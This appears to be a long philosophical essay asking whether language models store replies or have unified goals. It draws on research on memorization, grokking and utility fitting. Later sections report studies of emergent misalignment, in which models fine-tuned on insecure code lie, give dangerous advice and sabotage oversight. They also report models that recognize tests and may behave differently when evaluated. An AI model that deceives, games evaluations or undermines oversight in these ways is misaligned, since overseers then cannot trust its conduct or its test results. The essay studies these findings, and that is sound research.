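Dennett claims that two conflicting interpretations of a person can be equally good, and he supports this with a simpler case in which Jones and Brown bet on the next dot in a series. Jones uses a simple pattern and expects many errors. Brown uses a more complicated pattern that predicts some of what Jones dismisses as noise. Both allow for their own error rates when they choose their bets, and both get rich. Neither can show that the other's pattern is an illusion.

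The same can happen with goals. Suppose a firm's AI adviser has made 1,000 decisions, each between two options. Jones thinks it wants clients to do well, and Brown thinks it wants them to keep paying the firm. Each theory takes 300 bits to state and mispredicts 50 decisions. The two theories share 30 of these errors. They make different predictions about 40 other decisions, and each is right about 20 of them.

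With 5 percent noise, encoding the 1,000 decisions given either theory takes about 286 bits. Including the theory itself, the complete description takes about 586 bits, compared with 1,000 for a list of the decisions. Both patterns are therefore real by Dennett's criterion. Suppose a client asks whether to cancel a service that costs him $4,000 a year and does nothing for him. Jones predicts that the adviser will tell him to cancel, and Brown predicts that the adviser will talk him out of canceling.

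If the adviser talks him out of it, Jones can treat this as noise, as Brown did with his own 20 defeats. An exception adds 4.3 bits to Jones's description, whereas a correct prediction would have added 0.07. The exception adds the same 4.3 bits whether the adviser persuaded someone to waste $4,000 or recommended a slightly worse day for a bank transfer. Description length doesn't measure how much harm an error does, so a reading can compress the record very well and still fail in the case that matters most.

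Dennett thinks some interpretations can be refuted. Someone who keeps defending a failing one will need increasingly far-fetched stories about what the subject believed. Observing more decisions may also settle the matter, especially if testers choose them well. Bennett asks whether a monkey that gives an alarm call wants its companions to believe there is a leopard nearby or only wants them to climb a tree. To find out, one needs situations in which companions who believed there was a leopard would do something other than climb. Similarly, the firm could give its adviser many more cases in which helping a client means losing his payments.

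Dennett insists, however, that further evidence need not always break the tie. Just before the adviser replies, an engineer who examined its workings could probably tell which option it was about to choose. But Dennett would say that the engineer was now predicting from the adviser's design rather than interpreting its goals, and that the prediction need not show that one reading had been right all along. For the client, the engineer's prediction is more useful than either reading.

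Clara's table leaves less room for disagreement because it gives the ideal reply in every case. The claim that it wants clients to do well therefore needs no exceptions. The claim that it is preparing for a theft predicts the same replies but takes more bits to state, so the benign claim compresses the table's behavior better.

This is a reasonable result for a complete table, which leaves out no behavior in which a theft could appear. It is less reassuring for someone who has seen only part of a system's behavior. Including a plan to rob the clients later makes a description of the behavior before the theft longer but no more accurate. An observer who always chose the shortest description would therefore attribute good intentions to a system that planned to steal, until the theft happened.

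## How far language models retrieve stored text

A large language model is a program that predicts text one token at a time, where a token is a word or piece of a word. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, picks one, and repeats. Its predictions depend on its parameters, the billions of numbers that training adjusts to fit an enormous amount of text. That text includes a lot of good advice, so a model that advises a client well might be doing roughly what Clara's table does. If it were, anyone who denies that the table has goals would have the same reason to deny that the model has any.

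### Reciting a passage and working out an answer

Researchers usually say that a model has memorized a passage if it reproduces the passage when given the beginning. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, applied a version of this test to 14 publicly downloadable models and 200 books. They gave a model 50 tokens from a book and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. They counted the passage as memorized if that probability was at least 0.1 percent. This threshold is stricter than it sounds because the tokens' probabilities multiply. A model that assigned each correct token a probability of 90 percent would reproduce all 50 with probability 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5 percent.

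How much stored text a model appears to retrieve depends on the test. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) reports that Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model reproduces about 7 percent of the passages tested from *The Great Gatsby* when it always picks the most likely next token. About 21 percent of the passages pass a test based on probabilities.

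A model can also complete a passage without having memorized it. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) give the example of a training text that contains a question about the value of 2¹⁰⁰ and the answer. A model that completes this text may have stored the 31 digits or calculated them. Morris and colleagues therefore measure memorization by description length. If a passage takes 200 bits to describe using a good general model of English, and 50 bits using the model under study as well, then the model under study has memorized 150 bits of the passage. The digits of 2¹⁰⁰ do not count as memorized if the general model can multiply.

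Cooper and colleagues checked their test on books that could not have been in a model's training data. One was a novel published in 2025, after Llama 3.1's training had ended. Apart from its copyright notice and some popular quotations, no passage came near the threshold. The model had about a one in ten quadrillion chance of producing even the most likely of these passages.

Most models had memorized very little of most books, but some models had memorized much more of some. The figures below give the share of each book made up of passages that a model would reproduce with at least 1 percent probability.

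| Model | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | *Sandman Slim* |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.9% | 0.4% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.5% | 0.3% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.4% | 0.3% |

Llama 3.1 70B generated a nearly exact copy of an entire Harry Potter novel when given its first few characters. But it had memorized only about 0.6 percent of passages drawn at random from a collection of books that includes the novel. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) reports nearly exact stretches of the same novel from four commercial models of 2025. The longest stretch from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was 9,070 words, and the longest from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was 821.

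When a model recites a novel, it does something very like looking up a stored reply. But Clara's table would need an entry for every conversation, and most conversations are not well-known texts that a model is likely to have memorized.

### How much a model can store

Morris and colleagues measured how much a language model can store by training small models on random strings. Each string had 64 tokens, and each token was equally likely to be any of 2,048, so a token carried 11 bits and a string carried 704. Because the tokens were random, a model could predict them better than chance only by storing them. As the researchers added strings, the amount that a model stored rose and then leveled off. A model with 6.86 million parameters reached about 25 million bits, enough for about 36,000 strings. Across models, the limit was about 3.6 bits per parameter.

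Other estimates differ somewhat. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) puts the published range at 2 to 4 bits per parameter. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) used the same kind of random data and found only about 0.78 bits per parameter in small models.

At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters could store 3.6 × 10¹² bits, or 0.45 terabytes. This is a long extrapolation, since the largest models in the random-string experiments had about 20 million parameters, but an error by a factor of a thousand would not change the conclusion of a comparison with Clara's table. McDermott estimated that a judge could open a conversation with any of 3.3 × 10³⁶⁷ messages. Even at one bit per reply, storing a reply to each would take about 10³⁵⁵ times the model's capacity.

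If each reply takes 100 bits, such a table could hold 36 billion replies in 0.45 terabytes. At Shieber's figure of one bit per character for English, that is enough to answer every likely message of up to about 35 characters. A client's question such as "Should I lend my brother $10,000?" is 33 characters long, so the table would be too small to cover a second message as well.

Models cannot store most of their training text either. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens. Its capacity would be about 29 billion bits, or one bit for every 520 tokens. A token of ordinary English carries several bits, so the model could not have memorized even a thousandth of that text word for word.

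Morris and colleagues also trained models on increasing amounts of real text. The models mostly memorized until the text exceeded their capacity. Beyond that point, they stored less about particular passages and became better at predicting new ones. The researchers mention that this may be because a model without room to store passages separately has to use the same information for many of them. With the largest collections, from which the researchers had removed duplicates, models completed passages from their training hardly more often than passages they had never seen. Famous novels are different, partly because other books and websites quote them so often.

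These measurements rule out a table of whole conversations, but a model could still be finding stored passages that resemble the conversation and patching them together, which would need far less storage. ELIZA carried on conversations using only a handful of key words. To find out whether models do more than this, researchers have to look at how the models produce their answers.

### A network that stopped looking up its answers

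In one small case, researchers have watched a network switch from looking up stored answers to applying a rule. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a network to add numbers modulo 113, which means subtracting 113 whenever the total reaches 113, so 55 + 71 gives 13. They gave it the answers for 30 percent of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs, about 3,830, but not the rule.

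The network began by memorizing. After about 1,400 epochs, or passes through the training pairs, it answered those pairs correctly but did badly on the others, just as a table with 3,830 entries would. This continued until around epoch 10,000, when it became almost perfect on pairs it had never seen. Researchers call such a late improvement grokking.

By taking the trained network apart, Nanda and colleagues found out how it adds:

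1. It turns each of the two numbers into a rotation around a circle.
2. It combines the two rotations into the rotation for their sum.
3. For every possible answer, it rotates back by that answer and takes the cosine of the angle that remains. The cosine is 1 if the answer is right, because the rotation is then back where it started.

If one hour were 1/113 of a circle, wrong answers close to the right one would also have cosines close to 1. The network avoids this by using five rotations, with hours 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 times as large. For 55 + 71, the answer 13 gets a cosine of 1 from each rotation, for a total of 5 if the rotations count equally. The answer 14 gets 0.71, −0.37, −0.65, −0.69 and −0.97, for a total of about −2.

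When the researchers deleted these five rotations from the network's calculations, its performance fell to chance. When they deleted everything else, its performance improved slightly. They then tried the first deletion on copies of the network saved during training. Early on, the network was not using the five rotations. Between about 1,400 and 9,400 epochs, deleting them did more and more damage to its answers on the training pairs, although its outward performance seemed not to change. The network was developing the rule while it still held the stored answers. It began to do well on new pairs only as the stored answers faded, from 9,400 to 14,000 epochs.

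The network switched from memorized answers to the rule because training penalized large parameters, and the rule needs smaller ones. Without this penalty or something similar, the network never learned the rule. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes grokking as a competition between a memorizing mechanism and a generalizing one, and reports that this account correctly predicted the reverse process, "ungrokking".

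McDermott's imaginary compiler turned a rule into a table without changing any reply. Nanda's network did the reverse on its 3,830 training pairs, replacing stored answers with a rule. Someone who saw only its answers to those pairs would have noticed no change after the first 1,400 epochs. The change was visible in its answers to the other 8,900 or so pairs, because it had no stored answers for them. Clara's table has no such gaps, so a client cannot test it this way.

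*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) calls the change a transition from rote memorization to "principled understanding". Whether or not "understanding" is the right word, the network has learned a method that covers every case, which makes it more like a pocket calculator than a table of sums.

### Removing what a model has memorized

Conversation has no single rule like addition modulo 113, and a large model contains both stored passages and more general methods. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) removed much of the stored text from OLMo-2 7B, a model whose training text is public, while keeping many of its general abilities.

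Merullo and colleagues ranked components of the parameters in three of the model's layers by how much a slight change to each would worsen the model's predictions, averaged over many texts. They then removed the lowest-ranked components. A component that helps only to recite one passage ranks low because changing it makes predictions much worse on that passage but hardly affects the average, whereas changing a component used for many kinds of text worsens predictions on nearly all text.

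The model had recited 99.9 percent of a set of memorized training passages exactly. Afterward it recited 3.4 percent. On a separate set of historical quotations, the figure fell from 99.9 to 16.1 percent. Other abilities held up much better:

| Task | Performance kept after the removal |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Answering questions from a supplied text | 93–99% |
| Recalling facts without a text | 74–86% |
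| Mathematics with a lot of arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorized passages | 3–16% |

Ranking by average effect would give no reason to keep one kind of entry over another in Clara's table, because no entry there affects more than one reply. In the language model, the ranking showed a difference, and the researchers did not have to specify which passages the model had memorized.

The results for facts and arithmetic are harder to interpret. In one problem, Seattle has 20 sheep, Charleston has four times as many, and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston. The altered model wrote out the same steps as before, reached 20 + 80 + 160, and gave the sum as 220 instead of 260. Merullo and colleagues leave open whether it lost memorized sums or a precise method of adding that it uses for little else. The model's recall of facts fell most for the rarest ones. Its accuracy in naming companies'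 chief executives fell by 78 percent, while its knowledge of countries' largest cities hardly changed, so the model may store different facts in different ways.

The removal also made the model somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text. OLMo-2 7B is a small model, and the proportions could be quite different in a larger one.

### Altered problems and new proofs

Testers can look for recitation without examining a model's internals by altering a familiar problem. If the answer is 260 when Seattle has 20 sheep, and changing the 20 to 30 makes it 390, a model that had only stored the original answer would still output 260. If a model solves 90 of 100 well-known problems but only 70 of the altered versions, and the altered versions are no harder, this suggests that about 20 of its correct answers depended on the problem having appeared in its training data. Testers can compare the difficulty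 of the two versions by giving both to people who have seen neither.

If the scores are equal, the model may still have stored the solution with blanks for the numbers, but that is already a simple rule, like the program that stored Pradeep's name. The result also applies only to the model tested, so a drop in an old model's score is weak evidence about its successors.

Altered problems stay close to solved ones, but in the autumn of 2026, AI produced solutions that had not existed anywhere. On October 6, OpenAI published a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that, for many optimization problems, doing even slightly better than a standard approximation method is NP-hard. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) counts the proof among 372 results that OpenAI released that day. According to the *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), an unreleased internal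 model produced them. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, told Aaronson that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code".

On November 20, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. He found it with Anthropic's model Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the proof was correct.

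Block's machine can make only the puns that its programmers thought of first. Nobody had thought of these proofs before, so the models could not have found them in their training text. The models did use what they had stored, since the Riemann proof relies on published theorems. Rubinstein (2026) has begun to catalog these theorems in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, a guide for human readers. Human researchers were also making progress. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) describes three computer scientists who hurried to publish their own milestone result as rumors of the AI proof spread.

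Even if the models only recombined familiar pieces, most of the difficulty was in choosing the right combination, and no stored list of right combinations existed. If a proof has 50 steps and each could be any of 1,000 familiar moves, there are 10¹⁵⁰ ways to combine them, and hardly any would prove the theorem. A program like Lean can help by rejecting bad steps, but trying steps and discarding the bad ones isn't looking up an answer.

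The proofs show that models can do more than retrieve text, but any particular reply may still involve nothing more, since the same model can work out one answer and retrieve the next.

### Libraries and librarians

*Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, by the philosopher Harvey Lederman and the linguist Kyle Mahowald, examines a view they call bibliotechnism, that models only pass on what people have written. The psychologist Alison Gopnik calls models a cultural technology, like a library or a printing press. The writer Ted Chiang compares prompting a model to searching a library for passages close to the prompt. Bibliotechnism implies that models have no beliefs, desires or intentions, and that their words can have only derivative meaning, like the words on a photocopy. "Shakespeare" on a photocopied page refers to the poet because whoever wrote the original used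 the name for him. The name would still refer to him if the page had blown into the copier.

Lederman and Mahowald argue that a sentence's being new is not enough to refute bibliotechnism. They imagine a simple program that takes a sentence about Shakespeare's birth and swaps in another name from its files. It might print "Barack Obama was born in 1564", which is false but meaningful, even if nobody has written it before. The words get their meaning from earlier uses, and the program keeps the original sentence's structure. Language models do this on a much larger scale. They write intelligible text because they learned from intelligible text, and would presumably write gibberish if they had learned from gibberish.

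A new proof could be meaningful in the same derivative way. But bibliotechnism also implies that cultural technologies are not responsible for new ideas, which is much harder to accept for the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture than for the sentence on Obama.

Lederman and Mahowald's own objection, the novel-reference problem, concerns new names. They asked OpenAI's GPT-4 to pick a historical figure, invent an unrelated name for that person, and state true facts about them. It described "Marion Starlight", who played a critical role in the French Revolution, belonged to the Committee of Public Safety and was executed. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, but presumably no one had ever called him that, so the name cannot have inherited its reference from the training text. In another example, a model draws a new picture out of keyboard characters, names its parts, and describes the picture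 using those names. Here even the named parts did not exist until the model drew them. Lederman and Mahowald assume that models can do this and ask what would follow.

A bibliotechnist could look for a person whose intentions give the new name its reference. Lederman and Mahowald consider four candidates:

- **People who rate the model's answers during training.** Models that never had such training also seem to write meaningful text.
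- **The model's makers.** The maker of a thermometer intends its readings to stand for temperatures, including ones nobody has thought of. But if a team had built the same model only to measure how probable sentences are, its words would seem just as meaningful.
- **The user who asks for the name.** If a random process happened to generate the same request, "Marion Starlight" would still seem to refer to Robespierre.
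- **The reader.** Lederman and Mahowald find this the most promising answer, but it has trouble explaining why the same marks would mean nothing if the wind had made them.

It is simpler to say that the model intends "Marion Starlight" to stand for Robespierre. This explains what it wrote and predicts how it would answer further questions about her. For an interpretivist, an attribution that explains and predicts so well is direct evidence that the model has the intention. Lederman and Mahowald add that this should affect anyone who thinks interpretivism might be true. Suppose you give interpretivism a 30 percent chance. You think the new names raise the probability that models have intentions from 50 to 90 percent if interpretivism is true, and leave it at 10 percent if it is false. Your overall estimate then rises from 22 to 34 percent.

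The Robespierre example is weaker than the picture example. A program could copy an encyclopedia article about Robespierre and replace his name throughout, and few people would say it intended anything. An interpretivist can answer that this program would fail at the first follow-up question, while a language model could keep answering.

Clara's table could also keep answering, because it has an entry for every follow-up question. So the novel-reference problem gives the interpretivist as much reason to attribute intentions to the table as to the model, and someone who agrees with Block about the table will not accept the argument as it stands. The measurements of storage show that a language model cannot be producing its replies in the way Block found so unintelligent, which removes one reason to deny that the model has intentions. They don't give people who reject interpretivism a reason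 to say that it has intentions, though Lederman and Mahowald think some functionalists should also count the model's behavior as evidence.

### Stored facts and goals

Suppose an AI adviser recites the legal limit on interest rates and then calculates what a client's loan will cost. Human advisers also memorize the law and use it for their own purposes, so the recitation does not show that the AI adviser lacks goals. Nor does the calculation show that it has any, since the network that adds modulo 113 also calculates. Clara and Irene could know the same laws and do the same sums, but they differ in why they mention the limit to this client.

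Merullo and colleagues' experiment suggests how a model could lose knowledge but keep its goals. If Clara forgot the legal limit, her advice would get worse, but she would still want her client to do well, just as a courier with a faulty map would still be heading for its target. Likewise, when the altered model gets a chief executive's name wrong, it has lost a fact, but we can't infer from the error what it was trying to do. To learn about its goals, researchers would need an intervention more like changing the target stored in the courier's planner. Neither this experiment nor the recitation of novels shows whether a model's good conduct is also stored case by case.

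## Whether a language model's good conduct is stored case by case

Developers train language models on examples of good conduct, such as refusing to help with a theft or warning a client about an expensive loan. A model that reasons well about everything else could still learn from these examples in either of two ways.

On the patchwork hypothesis, a language model acquires many separate reactions, each for one kind of case. It refuses to answer questions about weapons, consoles people who mention a death, and warns about high interest rates, and these reactions have nothing in common except that its developers wanted all of them. On the unified-disposition hypothesis, the reactions share a cause, and a goal, such as helping people without harming others, describes them compactly.

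The size argument against Clara's table does not rule out a patchwork, which needs one reaction for each kind of case rather than one for each conversation. Ten thousand reactions of 1,000 bits each would take up 10 million bits. At 3.6 bits per parameter, fewer than 3 million parameters could store them, and large models have billions.

The hypotheses do make different predictions:

| | Patchwork | Unified disposition |
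|---|---|---|
| A situation unlike any in training | Good conduct only if some existing reaction happens to fit | Good conduct wherever the model can work out what would help |
| Retraining on a few bad examples | Changes in those cases and close relatives | Changes in unrelated cases too, in the same direction |

Suppose a landlord asks a model for a letter that will frighten a tenant into moving out without breaking any law, and the model saw no similar request in training. A model with a patchwork of separately learned cases might refuse because the request resembles harassment, or comply because it resembles ordinary business correspondence. A model with a unified good disposition would consider what the letter would do to the tenant. A model could also fall between the two, with a few broad dispositions that each cover many topics.

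### Retraining on insecure code

The best-known evidence on retraining comes from Jan Betley and colleagues' *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They fine-tuned, or further trained, finished models on about 6,000 coding examples. In each example, the user asked for ordinary code, and the assistant supplied code with a security flaw without mentioning the flaw. The models then behaved badly on questions unrelated to code. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that they praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that the effect was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and in an open model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

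A lookup table could not respond like this. If a technician replaced 6,000 coding replies in Clara's table with insecure ones, its advice about loans would stay the same. In a patchwork, the damage would spread only slightly further. The model might write worse code and give worse advice about passwords, but its answers to medical questions should stay the same.

Betley and colleagues also trained models on secure code, and on insecure code that the user had requested for educational purposes. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) notes that neither control had the same effect. The educational examples matter most here because the assistant still wrote insecure code, and the main difference was its reason for doing so. The models seem to have learned from what the examples suggested about the assistant's intentions, rather than only from the code.

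Later experiments extended the result beyond code. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on bad advice in several fields. Each set of bad advice made the model behave worse in general, while good advice in the same fields did not. Reinforcement learning with a grader that rewarded bad advice had the same effect. Rewarding models for cheating on real coding tasks was a partial exception. It increased deception and sabotage of oversight but produced no broad change.

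*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes the phenomenon as robust across model families and sizes. Even a single rank-1 adapter can produce it, though this add-on can shift one layer's output only along a single direction. Similarly, changing "lower" to "higher" in the courier robot's planner reversed its behavior on every map. If such a small change to a model affects its conduct on so many topics, its reactions cannot all be independent.

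### A unified disposition need not be a good one

These results show that many kinds of bad conduct can arise together. They are weaker evidence that the good conduct was unified beforehand. A model might store its good reactions case by case and still be able to imitate villains because its training data contains many stories about them. Fine-tuning could then strengthen the imitation until it overrode the good reactions.

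Some findings fit this possibility. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* reports the same broad change in "helpful-only" models, which developers train to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful ones. So the change does not depend on damaging a safety disposition from earlier training. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) compares four models whose original training text differed in its content about AI behavior. Some behaved considerably better than others at first, but fine-tuning on risky financial advice, bad medical advice or extreme sports made all four broadly misaligned.

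Researchers still disagree about the cause. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* lists three kinds of explanation: fine-tuning strengthens a misaligned character the model could already play, the model responds to the intent or context that the examples imply, or the breadth comes from the training process itself.

Even if the good conduct was unified before fine-tuning, its cause need not be concern for users. A model that aimed only to win its graders' approval would also behave well on many topics, for a single reason. If new examples taught it that graders now approved of harm, its conduct might change on all those topics at once. Irene's kindness to her clients is as unified as Clara's, because all of it comes from her plan to rob them. Retraining experiments can show that different behaviors share a cause, but they do not identify it.

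### Training on one kind of good conduct

A more direct test is whether training on one kind of good conduct improves other kinds. Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas*, tried this with Mistral 7B, a small open model that they had first trained only to be helpful. They prepared the examples as follows:

1. Collect a harmful request, such as a question about the best time of day to rob a convenience store, and a helpful-only model's answer to it.
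2. Have another model criticize and rewrite the answer according to a short written constitution.
3. Train the small model on the request paired with the rewritten answer.

Three of the four constitutions drew on consequentialism, Kantian ethics and virtue ethics respectively, and the fourth described an assistant that defers to human authority. For each constitution, the researchers trained one model on 500 examples from many safety categories, one on 500 examples about harassment, and one on 500 examples about illegal acts. They also trained every model on 500 ordinary helpful examples. They removed any harassment example that also involved weapons, and any example about illegal acts that also involved misinformation, so that they could test the models on categories absent from their training.

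With all four constitutions, the narrowly trained models did significantly better than the original model on a general safety benchmark and on the categories left out of their training. This is hard to explain if each category has its own stored reaction. But a single very broad reaction, such as refusing anything that sounds harmful, might be enough to produce these improvements, and it would hardly count as a goal.

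Del Pinal and colleagues therefore also asked the models whether they endorsed various ethical statements. A model trained on consequentialist answers to requests from one category agreed significantly more with consequentialist statements than with deontological ones. A habit of refusing requests would not produce this difference. The result suggests that the training conveyed something of the outlook behind the answers, although it shows only what the model says it endorses.

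The constitutions also differed in how well they carried over. The models trained on many categories ranked in a different order from those trained on one. A developer who compares training methods only on familiar kinds of cases could therefore choose one that does worse on unfamiliar ones.

### Conduct that depends on the context

Dubiński and colleagues found that a model's conduct can depend on irrelevant details of a prompt, which should not happen if the conduct comes from a unified disposition. In one experiment, they fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20 percent of which were for fish and contained a poisonous ingredient, while the rest were harmless and contained no fish. The model gave no harmful answers to eight general questions. The researchers then gave the same questions a nautical theme. When a user said they were bored on a fishing trip, 8.7 percent of the answers were harmful,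 compared with none when the user was bored on a road trip.

The difference was larger when they mixed the original insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90 percent of the examples were insecure code, GPT-4o gave harmful answers to less than 0.4 percent of the standard questions. That rose to 25 percent when the prompt asked for answers formatted like code. Models trained on the educational examples had seemed harmless in 2025, but they also behaved badly when prompts resembled those examples.

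Neither hypothesis quite predicted that the bad conduct would be broad but confined to certain contexts. It is broad in that requests for code-like answers bring out harmful replies unrelated to security flaws. Dubiński and colleagues suggest that models learn "conditional personas", so a model may have several unified dispositions and switch between them on cues that would mean nothing to a person.

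This complicates attempts to repair a model. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* reports that 200 harmless examples completely suppressed the misalignment from insecure code. Dubiński and colleagues gave such models up to 10,000 harmless examples and still found bad conduct on prompts with coding cues. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that rapid recovery can be an artifact. A few good examples seemed to undo the damage almost at once, largely because the good and bad examples differed in length. When the researchers evened out the lengths, they could repeatedly switch models between good and bad conduct. Fairly superficial features of a small dataset can therefore affect these models' conduct, whatever unites it.

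### Fitting one utility function to a model's choices

Another way to look for unity, without retraining the model, is to ask it to make many choices and check whether they are consistent with each other. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They asked 23 models to choose the preferred outcome in many pairs, presenting each pair in both orders. They then looked for a utility function, which assigns each outcome a number that is higher the more the model prefers it.

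Models do not always answer the same way, so each outcome *x* gets an average utility μ(*x*) and a variance σ²(*x*). The predicted probability that the model chooses *x* over *y* is

Φ[(μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*))],

where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *z*. If the averages are 1.0 and 0.4 and the variances are 0.36 and 0.64, the model should choose *x* with probability Φ(0.6), or about 73 percent.

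Mazeika and colleagues found that a utility function predicted larger models' choices better than smaller models' choices. They also checked for cycles, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Choosing at random would produce cycles in a quarter of all triples, but the largest models produced them in less than 1 percent. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 percent of the time.

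This is a real pattern in Dennett's sense, because listing a preference for each of the 124,750 pairs of outcomes would take 124,750 bits, while ranking all 500 outcomes takes only about 3,800. But the ranking could itself be stored case by case. A model that had stored an arbitrary score for each outcome would never produce a cycle of preferences, even though nothing would connect one score with another.

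Testing whether the scores are coherent requires varying the outcomes. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) took 100 of the outcomes and made three better and three worse versions of each. They had models compare all seven versions with 30 other outcomes. If a model's preferences are coherent, improving an outcome should never make the model less likely to choose it over the same alternative. On average, only 59.5 percent of the seven-step sequences met this condition. The best result was 80.1 percent, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning turned on. When comparing two versions directly, the models chose the better one 97.3 percent of the time, so they could tell which versions were better.

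The condition is strict, since a single small dip anywhere in a sequence counts as a failure. The quality of a version still helped predict choices the researchers had held back, so the models' preferences mostly moved in the right direction. The differences between subjects are more informative. With reasoning on, models met the condition in 89 percent of sequences about life and species but only 39 percent of those about personal freedom. A patchwork of preferences, well organized on some subjects and not on others, would produce differences like this, but a single utility function might too if the versions on one subject were closer in value.

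Some of the inconsistency may have little to do with a model's own preferences. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) asked models how much a described person would pay for various things, and concluded that no single utility function could faithfully summarize the answers. The models were judging someone else's preferences, so they may just be bad at making such judgments consistently.

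### Preferences that change with the question

Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o seemed willing to trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) asked GPT-4o to compare lives in the same 11 countries. It also favored some countries over others on a four-point scale with no neutral option, but it chose "No preference" for every pair on a five-point scale with a neutral midpoint.

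Khan and colleagues conclude that such preferences are largely products of how researchers ask about them. They also gave five models questions from international opinion surveys, and found that reversing the order of the options, or asking for a number instead of the words, often changed the answers by more than the typical difference between countries. *Mind the Gap* (2026) found that neutral answers are common elsewhere too. When 24 models were asked directly about their preferences and could answer that they had none or that it depended, they did so in 48.2 to 100 percent of cases.

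Forced choices may still reveal a bias. A person who insists that all lives are equal might show a consistent bias if made to choose quickly, and we would not dismiss it just because it disappeared when they could decline to choose. GPT-4o's neutral answer could also be a stored reaction to a sensitive question. An interpretivist has to explain both sets of answers, and neither "it values Japanese lives more" nor "it values all lives equally" can do that without a further claim about how the model handles questions.

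*PriceBench* (2026) tests how models trade price against quality when they choose bookings for a customer. A brief description of the customer raised the amount that one model, Gemma2 9B, would pay for quality from $70 to $215. But across six models, four changes of format affected how sharply the models chose but not the direction of their preferences. For choices of this kind, the direction of a preference seems more reliable than its size.

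*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) tests whether such preferences influence anything except answers about preferences. Zhou and Ackerman fitted utility functions to seven models, and these functions predicted 94.4 percent of held-out choices. They then asked the models to write pieces such as essays and grant abstracts, and told them that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if their work won a competition. Other AI models judged the writing without knowing which outcome the prompt had offered.

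| Comparison | How often judges preferred the first |
|---|---|
| Outcome the model ranked high vs. one it ranked low | 51.2% |
| Strong appeal for effort vs. none | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer vs. "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome vs. none | 40.5% |

The models wrote no better for outcomes they had said they preferred, although they did write better when the prompt appealed for effort. The size of the difference in utility did not matter either. The simplest reading is that these utilities describe how a model answers one type of question and predict little about its other behavior, though a person might also write equally well for any good cause out of professional pride.

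The models wrote worse when success would fund something harmful, even though the task itself was ordinary. Zhou and Ackerman chose causes that developers had probably trained the models to oppose, so the result could reflect either a general aversion to harm or a set of learned reactions to those causes that carry over into essays.

### Passing a test without having the disposition

Developers usually judge a model's conduct with a suite of test scenarios, but a model can do well on such a suite for reasons that have little to do with its conduct elsewhere. It may have learned the approved answers because the scenarios or close copies were in its training data. Or it may recognize that it is being tested and behave differently than it would otherwise.

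Existing tests have a practical problem in that models may recognize them as tests. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, examined MASK, a widely used benchmark of honesty. In one scenario, the model is a secret agent guarding classified documents, and the President asks whether there has been a breach. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro answered with a false assurance, but it also described its ramrod posture and unwavering eyes, as if it were writing a story. When the researchers asked several models whether real users would write such prompts, the larger and newer ones rated most of them implausible. When asked to guess the job of the person who wrote each prompt, Gemini 2.5 Pro often answered "AI safety researcher", but it rarely gave that answer for prompts from real applications.

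Smith and colleagues caution that a model may not consider whether a scenario is realistic until someone asks. Their results also show that recognizing an unrealistic scenario can distort a test in either direction. A model might behave better than usual because it recognizes a test, or lie freely because it thinks the scenario is fiction.

Developers can test for memorized answers with scenarios they kept out of the training data. These scenarios are less useful for detecting good conduct that depends on recognizing a test, because a new scenario can look just as artificial as an old one. Testers can check for that dependence by comparing a model's conduct in artificial scenarios with its conduct in realistic ones that raise the same issue.

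Altered scenarios help to distinguish a disposition from a stored reaction. Moving a question from a road trip to a fishing trip should not change the model's advice, but changing the interest rate on a loan sometimes should. A good adviser warns a client who plans to borrow at 40 percent, but the same warning would be strange at 4 percent. A model that gives it anyway is probably reacting to words like "borrow". A tester who checks only the original scenario would miss this.

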